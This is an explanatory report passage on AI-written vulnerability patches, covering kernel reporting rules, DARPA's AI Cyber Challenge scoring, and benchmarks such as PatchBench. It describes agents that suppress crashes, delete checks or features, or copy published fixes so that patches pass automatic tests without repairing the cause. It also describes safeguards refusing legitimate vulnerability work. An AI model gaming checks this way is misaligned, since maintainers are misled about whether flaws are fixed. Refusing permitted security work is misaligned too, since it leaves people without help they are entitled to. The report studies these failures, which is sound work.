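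The public route also makes a bad patch more harmful. A patch that suppresses the crash without fixing its cause shows attackers roughly where the cause is while users remain vulnerable. Under an embargo, the maintainer could find the mistake before outsiders saw the code.

### Can an assistant that finds a bug nearly always fix it?

Kernel developers have not all agreed on whether AI is better at finding bugs or writing code. In January, Rostedt (2026) wrote in *Documentation* that AI was a much better bug finder than code creator. In May, Tarreau wrote nearly the opposite, describing many AI tools as "better at writing code than evaluating it". Both were giving impressions from experience, and the models changed considerably in the months between.

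There is a reasonable case for the premise, because an assistant usually has to trace how the program reaches the faulty state to show that a bug is real, and by then it may have done most of the work of finding a repair. Adding a missing check or correcting a size is enough to fix many memory errors. Kroah-Hartman thinks these tools can supply fixes very easily and uses one this way, finding a problem with a machine nicknamed "Clanker T1000", writing the fix, taking responsibility for it and submitting it publicly. But Kroah-Hartman is one of the most experienced kernel developers in the world, and the results may be a poor guide to what a newcomer's assistant would produce.

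Finding a bug and fixing it also require different knowledge. One bad path through the code is enough to prove that a bug exists, but a correct patch has to work on every path, including those that other parts of the kernel rely on. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in 2025, the competing systems patched 11 of the 18 previously unknown flaws they found. The seven they left unpatched are more than "a few very rare cases", though today's models are stronger. Human experts also get fixes wrong. In 2006 a Debian developer removed code that a memory checker had flagged, which made the distribution's cryptographic keys guessable. Dahlman argued more broadly in April 2026 that AI had sped up the discovery of flaws more than their repair. At the time, models wrote code that was both correct and secure only about half the time, even on simple benchmarks.

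It's FOSS describes a bug that took Torvalds 18 reboots to fix with an AI's help, although the final patch was a single line. The site thinks that someone who didn't know the code would have let the AI declare the bug unfixable and give up. That is a guess, and one difficult bug can't show how common such cases are. Still, the example suggests that "able to fix" may be a better description of an assistant working with an expert than of one working alone.

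Sometimes an assistant has no authority to choose the best repair. When reports of AI-found bugs came in about a driver called vme_user, Kroah-Hartman removed the driver. An assistant following the nine steps might have written a correct fix for each bug and left the kernel with code that its maintainers no longer wanted. Human reporters are asked not to trouble a maintainer about unimportant bugs in a file that has one maintainer and hasn't changed for over a year, which partly covers such cases.

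The premise matters less if maintainers accept reports whose fixes have failed. Andrew Morton, another senior kernel developer, argued in January that the project should do nothing to impede AI-generated bug reports, even if that meant dealing with poor fixes, because a report is useful enough to justify the effort of discarding its fix. Rostedt agreed. Their argument supports asking for an attempt, but counts against rejecting a report because it lacks a working fix.

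### What has happened to the reports

Nobody has published data on whether the rule improved the reports. A useful comparison would need the share of AI-assisted reports that arrived with a working fix before and after the procedure was introduced, and how often maintainers accepted those fixes. The tag gave AI-assisted patches a consistent label, so dropping it has made this comparison harder. Under the kernel's broader guidelines, contributors are still asked to describe the tools they used, but not in a standard format that would be easy to count.

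There is some anecdotal evidence that AI tools read the instructions. In early May, Tarreau remarked that they were "pretty good at swallowing our doc updates" and that reporters now mostly followed the documents. His remark helps explain why the developers would write a procedure for the assistant, but it predates that procedure and was an impression from a few weeks of email.

By November, Tarreau was preparing 14 changes to the kernel's documentation and had found that a fair number of reports to the security list still showed no sign that their senders had read the security guide. This may be partly because two other documents gave the list's address, and the changes removed it from both. They also made the guide more consistent after six months of small edits. A long set of rules that changes this often is hard for human reporters to follow, though an assistant can reread it each time.

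The most hopeful sign comes from BPF, the part of the kernel that lets users run small, checked programs inside it. On 8 November, Torvalds relayed a report from BPF's maintainer, Alexei Starovoitov, that fixes there were now outpacing new bug reports. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) quotes Torvalds as writing that much of the kernel's recent work "was driven by various AI fixes". He also wrote that most other areas probably hadn't reached the same point as BPF.

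If BPF's developers keep this up, they will start to clear their backlog, which is the goal of a patch requirement. But Torvalds didn't credit the rule, and the fixes could just as easily have come from maintainers using AI on their own code as from outsiders following the nine steps. Better models could also have produced the same change without any rule. A count of fixes also doesn't show how many removed the cause of the bug.

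## DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that paid more for patches than for finds

The kernel's developers tell AI assistants to fix what they find, while DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, tried rewarding fixes. In its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, a system could earn three times as many points for repairing a flaw as for proving it existed. The entries ran on models such as GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, which newer models have since overtaken, so the results are a poor guide to what agents can repair today. The contest is more useful as a trial of rewarding repair, partly because its organisers kept detailed records of the patches that failed.

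### Seven systems and 63 planted flaws

Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final. Each finalist's system searched for flaws and repaired them for about 143 hours with no human help. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final using its database, the teams' code and discussions with the teams and organisers. They had unusually good access, but some of them were on the winning team or worked for Kudu Dynamics, which organised the contest for DARPA.

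The organisers planted 63 flaws, 40 in C code and 23 in Java, in copies of real open-source projects, including curl, libxml2 and the network analyser Wireshark. Most were new flaws modelled on old ones, so that the AI models couldn't just reproduce a published fix. In two-thirds of the scored challenges, each team's system received a recent change to the code and had to find what that change had broken. In the rest, the flaws could be anywhere in the project. Each team had up to $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for AI models, far more than a volunteer maintainer could spend.

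A flaw counted only if a system could use it to crash one of the test programs that came with the challenge. This rule excluded many design flaws.

### How the scoring favoured repair

Systems could earn points in four ways:

| Submission | Points |
|---|---|
| A proof of concept that reliably causes a crash | 1 to 2 |
| A patch | 3 to 6 |
| A verdict on whether another tool's warning is right | 0.5 to 1 |
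| A bundle, which links findings about the same flaw | −7 to 7 |

The first three lost value steadily and were worth half as much at the deadline. According to Zhang and colleagues, the organisers set the weights by how much of a developer's time each submission would save, or waste if it was wrong.

Under the rules in DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), a system that proves a flaw immediately, patches it and correctly links the two earns 2 points for the proof, 6 for the patch and 4 for the link, for a total of 12. A system that only proves the flaw earns 2.

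DARPA then adjusted each team's points on each challenge for accuracy. It multiplied them by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of the team's submissions on that challenge that were accurate:

| Accuracy (r) | Calculation | Multiplier | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 − 0.1⁴ | 0.9999 | 0.01% |
| 50% | 1 − 0.5⁴ | 0.9375 | about 6% |
| 40% | 1 − 0.6⁴ | 0.8704 | about 13% |

The penalty for a single failed patch was therefore very small. Suppose a system had just earned 2 points for proving a flaw and had a patch that might not work. If it submitted the patch without linking it to the proof and the patch failed, half of its submissions would be inaccurate and its score would drop to 1.875. If the patch worked, the score would rise to about 8. The patch would be worth submitting if it had more than a 2% chance of working. No maintainer would want patches with so little chance of working.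 Repeated failures were penalized more heavily, and nine failed patches alongside that one proof would have removed about two-thirds of the points.

The test of a good patch was stricter than the accuracy penalty. A patch had to compile and pass all the available functional tests, which could include private ones written by the organisers. It also had to stop every crashing input that any team or the organisers had produced for the flaw. *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025), by Trail of Bits, a finalist, explains that this encouraged patches that fix the root cause instead of filtering out one input. The check against many crashing inputs would be hard to copy outside a contest, because a maintainer who receives an ordinary report usually has only one proof of concept.

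DARPA also banned unrealistic patches that hide a flaw. In its example, a program releases the same memory twice, and a system could "fix" this by deleting every instruction that releases memory. Patches that compiled but failed the functional tests earned nothing, though they didn't count as inaccurate, because developers normally revise a patch after a failed test.

### The rule that DARPA dropped after the semifinal

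In the semifinal, held in August 2024, a system had to prove that a vulnerability existed before it could submit a patch for it. DARPA's *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) required each patch to carry an identifier that the scoring server issued only after the team's own proof had scored. Zhang and colleagues call this a design flaw because it held back systems that were good at repair but weak at discovery. In the final, a system could submit a patch without its own proof, and the organisers tested the patch against everyone's crashing inputs.

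The semifinal rule required a system to find a vulnerability before it could submit a patch, while a strict patch requirement makes a system produce a patch before it can report the vulnerability. Both rules lose the work of a system that is good at only finding or only patching.

The change did allow some useful patches. In shadowsocks, a tool for getting around internet censorship, the organisers had planted the same mistake at five places in one large function. Three systems recognised the pattern and repaired all the instances together, including some they had never proved.

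Semifinal systems found 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15, according to Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. Finalists did much better, finding 54 of 63 and patching 43. The final's 68% patch rate is the share of all 63 flaws, although DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) describes it as the share of identified flaws. The systems patched about 80% of the flaws they found.

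This improvement can't be credited to the new scoring. Semifinalists had four hours and $100 of AI use per challenge, while finalists had much larger budgets, more time and better models. Patches were also already worth more than finds in the semifinal, and DARPA ran no comparison in which the two were worth the same. The results therefore can't show how much extra repair work the higher reward for patches produced, although all seven finalists built systems that wrote patches.

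### Why some teams' patches were more accurate

The teams differed enormously in how many of their patches were accurate:

| Team, in order of final score | Patches counted | Accurate | Wrote patches for unproven flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 83.8% | No |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 79.2% | No |
| Theori | 63 | 31.7% | Yes |
| Fuzzing Brain | 60 | 23.3% | Yes |
| Shellphish | 11 | 100% | No |
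| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 75.0% | No |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 33.3% | Yes |

Only 99 of the 202 patches were accurate, and Theori and Fuzzing Brain submitted 89 of the 103 inaccurate ones. All 11 of Shellphish's patches were accurate, but that is a small sample, and the flaws it patched may have been easier to fix.

Zhang and colleagues found that the more accurate systems tested patches on several crashing inputs, fuzzed the patched program, or had an AI model criticise the work. Shellphish did all three, trying up to 20 crashing inputs per flaw and then fuzzing the patched program for five minutes. Team Atlanta had eight patching agents that used different methods, and it tested the winning patch against all its proofs of concept before submitting it. Trail of Bits divided the job among four agents, one each to work out the cause, plan the fix, write it, and analyse any failure.

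Thorough testing can't be the whole explanation, because Theori also tested its patches against every proof of concept it had. The four teams with at least 75% accuracy also wrote patches only for flaws they had proved and worked out the smallest set of patches that would cover all their known crashes, while Theori, Fuzzing Brain and Lacrosse did neither.

Since these two habits went together, it is hard to say which mattered more. Writing a patch for a flaw that may not exist obviously risks producing an inaccurate one. But DARPA also counted surplus patches as inaccurate, even if they worked, so some of the failures may have been duplicates. Zhang and colleagues lean towards this explanation, because most of the failures came in bursts on one or two challenges and the systems were writing patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates.

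The accuracy penalty took 16.3 points from Theori and dropped it from second place to third, which paid $1.5 million less. Even so, the scoring was arguably too lenient. Theori finished only 4% behind Trail of Bits, with 20 accurate patches to Trail of Bits' 19. A maintainer would have noticed a much bigger difference, because Trail of Bits submitted five patches that were scored as inaccurate and Theori submitted 43. Even if many of the 43 were working duplicates, reviewing them would still have taken a maintainer much of that time.

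The final ranking is also a poor measure of patching skill. Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits mainly because its system kept running, while several others stalled or crashed. The tasks were demanding; compiling Wireshark, for instance, took about a terabyte of disk space. 42-b3yond-6ug earned the second-most points for finding flaws but came sixth because it lost most of its patch points to a bug in how it submitted its work.

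The contest also gives some idea of how long a required attempt might take. Teams took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, though this average excludes flaws for which they never submitted one.

DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task, but it counted any successful submission as a task, including a judgment about whether a warning was correct. The seven teams spent a total of about $359,000, or roughly $3,600 for each accurate patch. That total also covered finding the flaws and all the failed attempts, so patching a flaw that had already been found would have cost less.

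### Patches that passed every automatic check and were still wrong

After the contest, Zhang and colleagues ran two AI agents on the planted flaws under laboratory conditions. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and the other was MultiRetrieval, one of Team Atlanta's patching agents. Both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The researchers ran each agent three times and combined the results. Experts then read the patches that had passed all the automatic checks.

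The experts judged 20 of Claude Code's 53 passing patches wrong (38%), and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%). Claude Code had therefore correctly repaired 33 of the 63 flaws, and MultiRetrieval 31. Someone relying on the automatic checks would have thought that MultiRetrieval had repaired 90% of the flaws, when it had repaired 49%.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the errors into five kinds:

- **Wrong cause.** The patch deals with the symptom, which is crash suppression. When a program got stuck in an endless loop, agents often added a fixed limit on the number of repetitions and left the reason for the loop in place.
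- **Incomplete fix.** The patch blocks one route to the flaw and leaves others open. In PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, an agent tightened the settings of an XML reader but missed a critical one.
- **Changed behaviour.** The crash is gone, but the program no longer does quite what it should. A patch to the image library libavif produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures, because it mishandled the neighbouring pixels that the colour conversion depends on.
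- **New bug.** In systemd, which starts and manages services on Linux, a patch removed an instruction that released memory, so the program gradually used up more than it needed.
- **Missing knowledge of the field.** In Wireshark, agents confused the length that a network packet claims to have with the length that the program has verified. Only the verified length is safe to trust.

The projects' tests had missed both kinds of regression, changed behaviour and new bugs. Better tests might have caught the wrong colours. A general test seems less likely to catch an agent's mistake about which packet length to trust, unless the test's author already understood the issue.

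These results are a serious problem for any rule that accepts a patch because it compiles, stops the crash and passes the project's tests, which are the three checks Google runs on its OSS-Fuzz patches. Current models probably make fewer of these mistakes, but automatic checks that miss wrong patches can't show whether the error rate has fallen, so somebody who understands the code still has to read at least a sample of the patches.

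Zhang and colleagues contrast the two laboratory agents' error rates with those of Team Atlanta (16%) and Trail of Bits (21%), and suggest that the more elaborate contest systems made fewer semantic mistakes. This is plausible, since the contest systems correctly repaired 16 flaws that neither laboratory agent could. But the percentages aren't directly comparable, because the laboratory figures cover only patches that had already passed the checks, while a contest patch could also count as inaccurate for failing to compile or for being surplus. PatchBench, a 2026 benchmark, has since tested more directly whether the same systems' patches repair the cause.

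### Half of the real flaws went unpatched

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA's early count, in August 2025, was 18, with 11 patched. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 previously unknown flaws in ten projects, of which the systems patched 12, or 48%.

This is well below the rate for planted flaws, where the systems patched 80% of those they found. The planted set probably made repair look easier than it is. Some of its flaws were textbook mistakes with standard fixes, and a few were artificial backdoors that an agent only had to delete. The real flaws may also have been harder to patch in C. By the August count, the systems had patched 11 of the 12 real flaws in Java and none of the six in C, though they had done about equally well in both languages with planted flaws.

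Twelve out of 25 is enough to show that, contrary to the kernel developers' premise, finding a flaw did not reliably lead to a fix in 2025, even when a fix was worth three times as much. But it doesn't measure how often a determined finder would have failed, because a system might have produced a bad patch, run out of time, or crashed before it started patching. The total also pools all seven teams, so the system that patched a flaw wasn't necessarily the one that found it. Carney notes that three of the 11 Java patches came without a proof.

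Carney, who managed the contest for DARPA, thought that finding a flaw might help a system patch it where other methods of writing code do poorly. The failures partly support this. Every contest system and both laboratory agents failed on seven planted Java flaws, four of which were endless loops, which leave little record of where the program went wrong. The systems relied heavily on crash reports to locate the cause of a flaw, so finding a flaw seems to help a system patch it mostly when the crash helps show where the cause is.

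Some of the real findings didn't need a patch. OpenSSF brought in the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, a non-profit that arranges security reviews, to deal with the findings after the contest. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* describes how engineers reproduced 27 candidate issues before contacting any maintainers. Some projects had already fixed theirs. Others, such as Apache POI, a library for Microsoft Office files, didn't consider the behaviour a security problem. Under POI's threat model, users should expect any type of exception when the library processes a document. An agent required to patch every crash would have written fixes that these projects didn't need. Woeste suggests that such systems should first check a project's documentation to see what the project counts as a security bug.

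OSTIF sent patches written by the systems along with several of the reports, but Woeste doesn't give the number that maintainers accepted. The teams have since used their systems on other software. By May 2026, Fuzzing Brain, which had the least accurate patches in the final, had found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 43 of them, and 36 had fixes in the projects' code. Woeste doesn't say whether the system or the maintainers wrote those fixes.

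## PatchBench, a 2026 test of whether AI patches repair the cause

After DARPA's contest, experts read AI-written patches and judged more than a third of those that had passed every automatic check to be wrong. But a model from early 2025 wrote those patches, and reading patches by hand is too slow to repeat for every new model. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI systems, whose automatic checks catch many patches that only stop a crash. The benchmark, released in September 2026, contains 213 flaws in 32 C and C++ projects. The most successful agent stopped the reported crash in 97.2% of the tasks but solved only 59.2%. This gap matters for a patch requirement because a finder who must send a tested patch will normally test it on the crash they reported.

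### Why an easier test looked almost solved

Shen and colleagues started from *SEC-bench*, an earlier benchmark of C and C++ flaws. An agent passes one of its patching tasks if the patched program compiles and the original proof of concept no longer crashes it. In 2025 the best agent passed 34.0% of them. In 2026 Shen and colleagues ran 300 of these tasks, and OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using GPT-5.6 Sol and at most $5 per task, passed 97.3%. Some of that rise must be real progress, but Shen and colleagues suspected that agents were also reproducing published fixes they had seen in training, and that many patches only suppressed the crash.

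To look for remembered fixes, PatchBench scored each AI patch from 0 to 1 for its similarity to the developers' own patch. The changed lines count for 60% of the score, and the logic and data flow of the surrounding code count for 40%. The score ignores comments and the wording of error messages, which an agent can vary without changing the repair. PatchBench counted a patch as memorised if it scored above 0.75, and on average 25% of the agents' patches did. The figure was 11% when the same models saw only the faulty code and couldn't explore the project or run anything.

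These figures probably overstate how much the agents remembered. Many memory errors have one obvious fix, such as adding a missing size check, and two competent programmers might write it almost identically. Shen and colleagues think that agents remember more because they see more of the surrounding code. But an agent that can explore and test should also find the right fix more often, and that fix will tend to look like the developers'. The researchers set the 0.75 threshold by asking people whether pairs of patches were similar, which can't show whether a model had remembered one of them.

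An agent with access to the web can look up a fix instead of remembering it. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes one run in which an agent fetched the official patch and followed its approach, and another in which the agent found the answer in the project's change history. A human programmer might sensibly do the same, but it makes a benchmark a poor guide to how well agents can patch newly found flaws, which have no published fix to copy.

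Shen and colleagues were also suspicious of where agents made their changes. When a sanitizer stops a program, it lists the functions that were running, each called by the one before. Codex changed a function on that list in 81% of its SEC-bench patches. That is often the right place, but in 92 of the 300 tasks the developers had made their fix somewhere else. For those tasks, 64% of Codex's patches still changed a function on the list and passed.

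### How an agent silenced a crash in mruby

One of the SEC-bench flaws was in mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language. mruby's compiler translates a program into simpler instructions, which its virtual machine carries out. Both must use the same method for passing arguments, the values a program gives to a function. The compiler passes up to 14 arguments separately but packs 15 or more into an array, a list the program handles as a single value.

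In one kind of assignment, the compiler miscounted the arguments and left 15 of them unpacked. The virtual machine is built to receive 15 arguments packed in an array, so it treated an ordinary value as an array. It then read memory it shouldn't have, and the sanitizer reported a crash in the virtual machine.

mruby's developers corrected the count in the compiler. The AI agent added a check in the virtual machine instead, at the point of the crash, to make sure that the value really was an array. This stopped the proof of concept from crashing the program, so the patch passed. But the compiler still miscounted, and other parts of the virtual machine that read arguments had no such check, so they could still crash. If the first argument happened to be an array, the new check let it through, and the virtual machine used the array's contents as the whole list of arguments. The program would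 then continue with the wrong values and give no warning.

This is crash suppression. It could easily mislead a maintainer because the patch is small, sits exactly where the sanitizer reported the problem, and stops the original crash. A maintainer who accepted it would probably close the report with the flaw still in the compiler.

### Making shortcuts harder

PatchBench includes only flaws like mruby's, where the cause lies away from the crash and an agent has to work backwards to find it. Shen and colleagues took them from ARVO, a collection of reproducible flaws in open-source software, and kept those that the developers had fixed outside the functions on the sanitizer's list. They also compared the functions running when the program first reached the site of the fix with those running when it crashed, and kept a flaw only if at most half of the functions in the two groups combined appeared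 in both.

The researchers then altered the code so that a remembered fix wouldn't apply. They put the flaw back into the newest version of the project where the developers' patch could still be reversed. Next they rewrote the surrounding code without changing what it did, for instance by renaming variables, restructuring loops or moving a condition into its own function.

After these changes, at most 1.4% of the patches from each of the three agents tested scored above 0.75 for similarity to the correct patch. About 40% of the new patches scored zero because they changed entirely different places from the correct patch. The low scores therefore partly reflect agents looking in the wrong place, and they don't prove that memory explained the earlier scores.

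The researchers also prepared a reference patch for each task by hand, because the developers' own fixes weren't always right. In Skia, a graphics library, the change that ARVO recorded as a fix only altered how the fuzzer's inputs were interpreted, so the old input stopped triggering the flaw even though it was still there. Shen and colleagues discarded cases like this and removed unrelated changes from the other fixes.

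An agent's patch then has to pass these checks:

1. **The original proof of concept.** The patched program must compile and no longer crash on it.
2. **Related crashing inputs.** The researchers fuzzed each flawed program for ten minutes close to the path that the original crash had taken, and for another ten minutes more widely. The first round found a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw, and the second found 4. A patch has to stop all of them.
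3. **Harmless inputs.** These cause no error in either the flawed program or the program with the reference patch. The agent's version must run them without a sanitizer error and produce the same results as the reference version, such as the same decoded values or files.
4. **Unit tests.** These are the project's own tests of individual parts of the program. The agent's version must pass every test that the reference version passes.

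The third check compares against the reference version because a correct patch sometimes has to change what the program does. In mruby, for example, the unpatched program was already passing the wrong arguments to some functions, so a patch that preserved its results would have left the mistake in place.

### Results for 11 agents

Shen and colleagues tested eight general coding agents and the top three systems from DARPA's contest. Each agent received the source code, the proof of concept, the sanitizer's report and the tools to build the program, but had no web access. The spending limit was $5 per task, except for Team Atlanta's Atlantis, which had a $20 limit because it runs several agents at once. The evaluation cost about $6,500, or roughly $2.80 per attempt.

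| Agent and model | Stopped the original crash | Solved the task | Failures per 100 patches that stopped the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 59.2% | 39 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 58.2% | 41 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 56.8% | 42 |
| Atlantis (Team Atlanta), GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.0% | 48.4% | 47 |
| OpenHands, Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 47.9% | 48 |
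| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 44.1% | 43 |
| Buttercup (Trail of Bits), GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3% | 42.7% | 41 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% | 56 |
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 38.0% | 56 |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 31.5% | 46 |
| RoboDuck (Theori), GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5% | 29.6% | 36 |
| Average | 83.1% | 45.3% | 45 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Codex stopped the original crash in 207 of the 213 tasks and solved 126, so 81 of the 207 patches that stopped the crash (39%) failed a later check.

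The share of crashes an agent stops is a poor guide to the quality of its patches. OpenHands stopped 96.2% of the crashes with GPT-5 and 77.9% with Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it solved slightly more tasks with Gemini.

The number of tasks solved isn't the best measure for a maintainer either, because an agent that gives up leaves no bad patch to review. Theori's RoboDuck solved the fewest tasks, but its crash-stopping patches were slightly more reliable than those of the other agents. RoboDuck ends a run if a patch fails to apply, and it lets the model stop when it isn't confident. It may have finished only the easier tasks. Still, the patches it holds back are probably worse, which is some reason to let agents report a failed attempt.

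The contest systems performed worse than the best general agents running the same models. Shen and colleagues attribute part of Atlantis's shortfall to restrictions that had compensated for the weaknesses of older models. For example, one of its agents could change only one function per patch. Most failures of the other two systems came from different limitations in their software. RoboDuck ended runs early, and Buttercup failed to find the relevant code in 23.5% of the tasks and wrote no patch for them. Team Atlanta likewise found in *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* that the choice of model mattered more than the software around it.

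Codex's success rate rose only from 59.2% to 61.5% when Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit from $5 to $15, and it didn't rise further at $25. At the standard limit, all 11 agents failed on the same 67 tasks, almost a third of the benchmark. A patch requirement with a modest spending limit on each attempt would therefore lose few good patches, at least with these agents. Letting an agent keep trying would mostly delay the report.

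### How the patches failed

Combining the published pass rates gives a breakdown of Codex's 87 unsolved tasks. In 25, the patch failed only on crashing inputs. In 48, it stopped every crash but failed on harmless inputs or unit tests. In the other 14, it failed both ways. Testing patches only on more crashing inputs would therefore have missed more than half of Codex's failures.

Patches rarely introduced new memory errors. Averaged across the agents, 95.7% of patches ran the harmless inputs without a sanitizer error, while 79.9% passed the unit tests and 75.5% produced the right output. So a finder who saw no sanitizer errors when running the patched program would have learned little about whether it still worked properly.

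Wrong output isn't always a regression, though, because the program may have produced it before the patch. Shen and colleagues read the 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison and concluded that none properly fixed the flaw. Fifteen changed the wrong part of the program, and three rejected valid inputs. The 75.5% therefore can't be converted into a regression rate, because the comparison also catches patches that leave the cause in place.

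The most common mistake was a check that was too local, which accounted for 41 of Codex's 81 bad patches that stopped the crash and a similar share of Claude Code's. In RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged one list just before the point where it overflowed, but other inputs carried the same bad values into different lists and overflowed those.

Other patches stopped all the crashes but kept the program from working correctly. In assimp, which loads 3D models, Claude Code prevented the overflow by rewriting a loop, but the program then returned the wrong number of faces for a model. In nDPI, which analyses network traffic, Buttercup stopped the crash by deleting the whole block of code that extracted details of encrypted connections, so nDPI lost that feature.

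The agents' checks were usually too narrow and less often rejected too many inputs. A maintainer reading the patch would probably notice a deleted feature, but a narrow check in a plausible place is harder to catch because the maintainer has to know how else the bad value could spread.

### How far the results apply to other flaws

PatchBench is hard by design, so its 39% rate of bad patches among those that stop the crash is not a good estimate for AI patches in general. Only 92 of the 300 SEC-bench flaws, or 31%, had a fix outside the functions the sanitizer listed. PatchBench also covers only C and C++ flaws that a sanitizer can detect, which leaves out most mistakes in permissions or logins. Shen and colleagues ran every model at medium reasoning effort, and several companies have since released stronger models.

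The same combination of Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol did much better on *PatchEval-Verified*, repairing 193 of 230 flaws (83.9%) in Go, JavaScript and Python projects. That benchmark checks whether someone could still exploit the flaw after the patch, which is a stricter test than checking that a crash is gone. But the flaws in it became public between 2015 and 2025, so the model may have seen some of the fixes. GPT-5.5 fixed half of the 20 more recent Python flaws in *CVE-Bench*, but the result is very uncertain with so few flaws.

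PatchBench may also be slightly too lenient. The researchers reviewed patches that had passed every check and found that 7.1% of Codex's left part of the cause in place. That is about nine of the 126, and counting them as failures would lower Codex's success rate to about 55%. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) explains that a patch can pass every replayed test and still leave the flaw reachable by another route.

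*Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap for more ordinary flaws. The researchers collected 209 flaws in 20 C and C++ projects, without requiring the cause to be far from the crash. They ran three repair tools with two older models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. The tools produced 2,952 patches that stopped the crash and passed the project's existing tests, but 1,250 of these patches (42.3%) failed the tests that developers had added with their own fix.

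One of the flaws was in a PHP function that produces a range of values. The function should accept a number together with text such as "0", and treat the text as a number. An AI patch stopped the crash by rejecting this combination with an error. PHP's existing tests didn't cover this case, but the developers' new test did.

Slightly more than half of the 1,250 failed patches broke a program's intended behaviour in this way, and another 41% changed the wrong function. Yu and colleagues also read the 1,702 patches that passed the new tests and found that 172 had only bypassed a check, for example by deleting it. With those included, 48% of all the patches were bad.

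Trying again often didn't help. Each flaw received up to 30 patches, yet for 28% of the flaws, every patch that passed the basic tests failed the developers' new ones. For another 31%, every patch that passed the basic tests also passed the new ones. The outcome seems to depend heavily on the flaw, and a finder running only the basic tests couldn't tell which kind of flaw they had.

Developers write their tests with their own fix in mind, so the tests may reject a different but acceptable fix. That probably explains some of the failures, but Yu and colleagues attributed only 4% of them to poor coding practice. The rest involved the wrong location or the wrong behaviour.

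Newer models do better on this kind of test. Le and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Yu's study, ran developers' tests on AI patches for 112 bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust. Of the patches that stopped the crash, 43.7% failed those tests with Claude Sonnet 4.0, compared with 43.2% with Sonnet 4.5 and 32.7% with Opus 4.7.

In the same study, at least 94.6% of each model's patches passed the projects' existing tests. A finder who reports that a patch passes the existing tests therefore gives the maintainer very little information.

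Better evidence about the crash doesn't solve the problem either. When Le and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.0 a readable proof of concept for each Go bug, the share of patches that stopped the crash rose from 69.4% to 95.2%, but the share that passed the developers' tests rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%. Vulnerability-finding agents usually have a proof of concept already, so they may be especially likely to write patches that look successful but don't repair the cause.

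The same problem can occur with flaws that don't cause crashes. Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *P2PATCH*, had one AI agent repair known flaws in C, C++ and Java software while another attacked the patched program. In 41% of runs, the patch blocked the first exploit, but the attacking agent then found a different way to exploit the same flaw.

The lowest success rate comes from 1Password, which makes a password manager. Its researchers had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write 6,080 patches for six recently disclosed flaws. Tarre (2026) reports in *AI patches fail to fix flaws, 1Password study finds* that 53.9% of the patches failed to fix the flaw, added a new one, or both. Only 26.0% were clean fixes. However, the total includes patches written from prompts that mixed correct and incorrect information, according to 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability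 to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*. Results also varied considerably between the six flaws, so another six could give a very different average.

### Newer models and the cost of checking their patches

The closest test of newer models is Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which requires a patch to stop the original crash and match the maintainers' fix on hidden inputs. On 5 November, a model called Wonder led the ranking with 80.4%, followed by GPT-6 Sol with 78.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered the best agent on PatchBench, scored 76.3%. These scores combine patching with finding flaws, so they aren't patch success rates. But GPT-6 Sol scored only 1.7 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which gives little reason to think it would do far better on PatchBench.

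Refusals also lowered some models' scores, because Vals AI counts them as failures and AI companies' safeguards sometimes block work on vulnerabilities. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4% with its ordinary safeguards and 74.6% under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.1%, well below GPT-6 Sol, more likely because of refusals than a lack of skill. An operator might therefore be unable to comply with a patch requirement because the model refuses to help, even if the model could write a good fix.

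Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, discusses tests in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 did ordinary programming tasks without being told that the code contained a flaw. These tests measured something different from PatchBench, but the article's estimate of review costs is more relevant here. Haynes, who writes for the security company Endor Labs, assumes that a person needs half an hour to check each patch.

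At half an hour per patch, a reviewer would need 50 hours to check 100 Codex patches from PatchBench that stop the crash. About 61 of them would be good, which works out to 49 minutes of review for each good patch. Reviews may take longer for these flaws, because the reviewer has to trace the crash back to a cause elsewhere in the program.

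## Regressions from patches written by people

People's patches fail too, so the failure rates of AI patches are hard to judge without a human comparison. The best-known example is from 2006, when Debian removed two lines of code from its copy of OpenSSL. For about two years, cryptographic keys generated on Debian, and on distributions based on it such as Ubuntu, were easy to guess.

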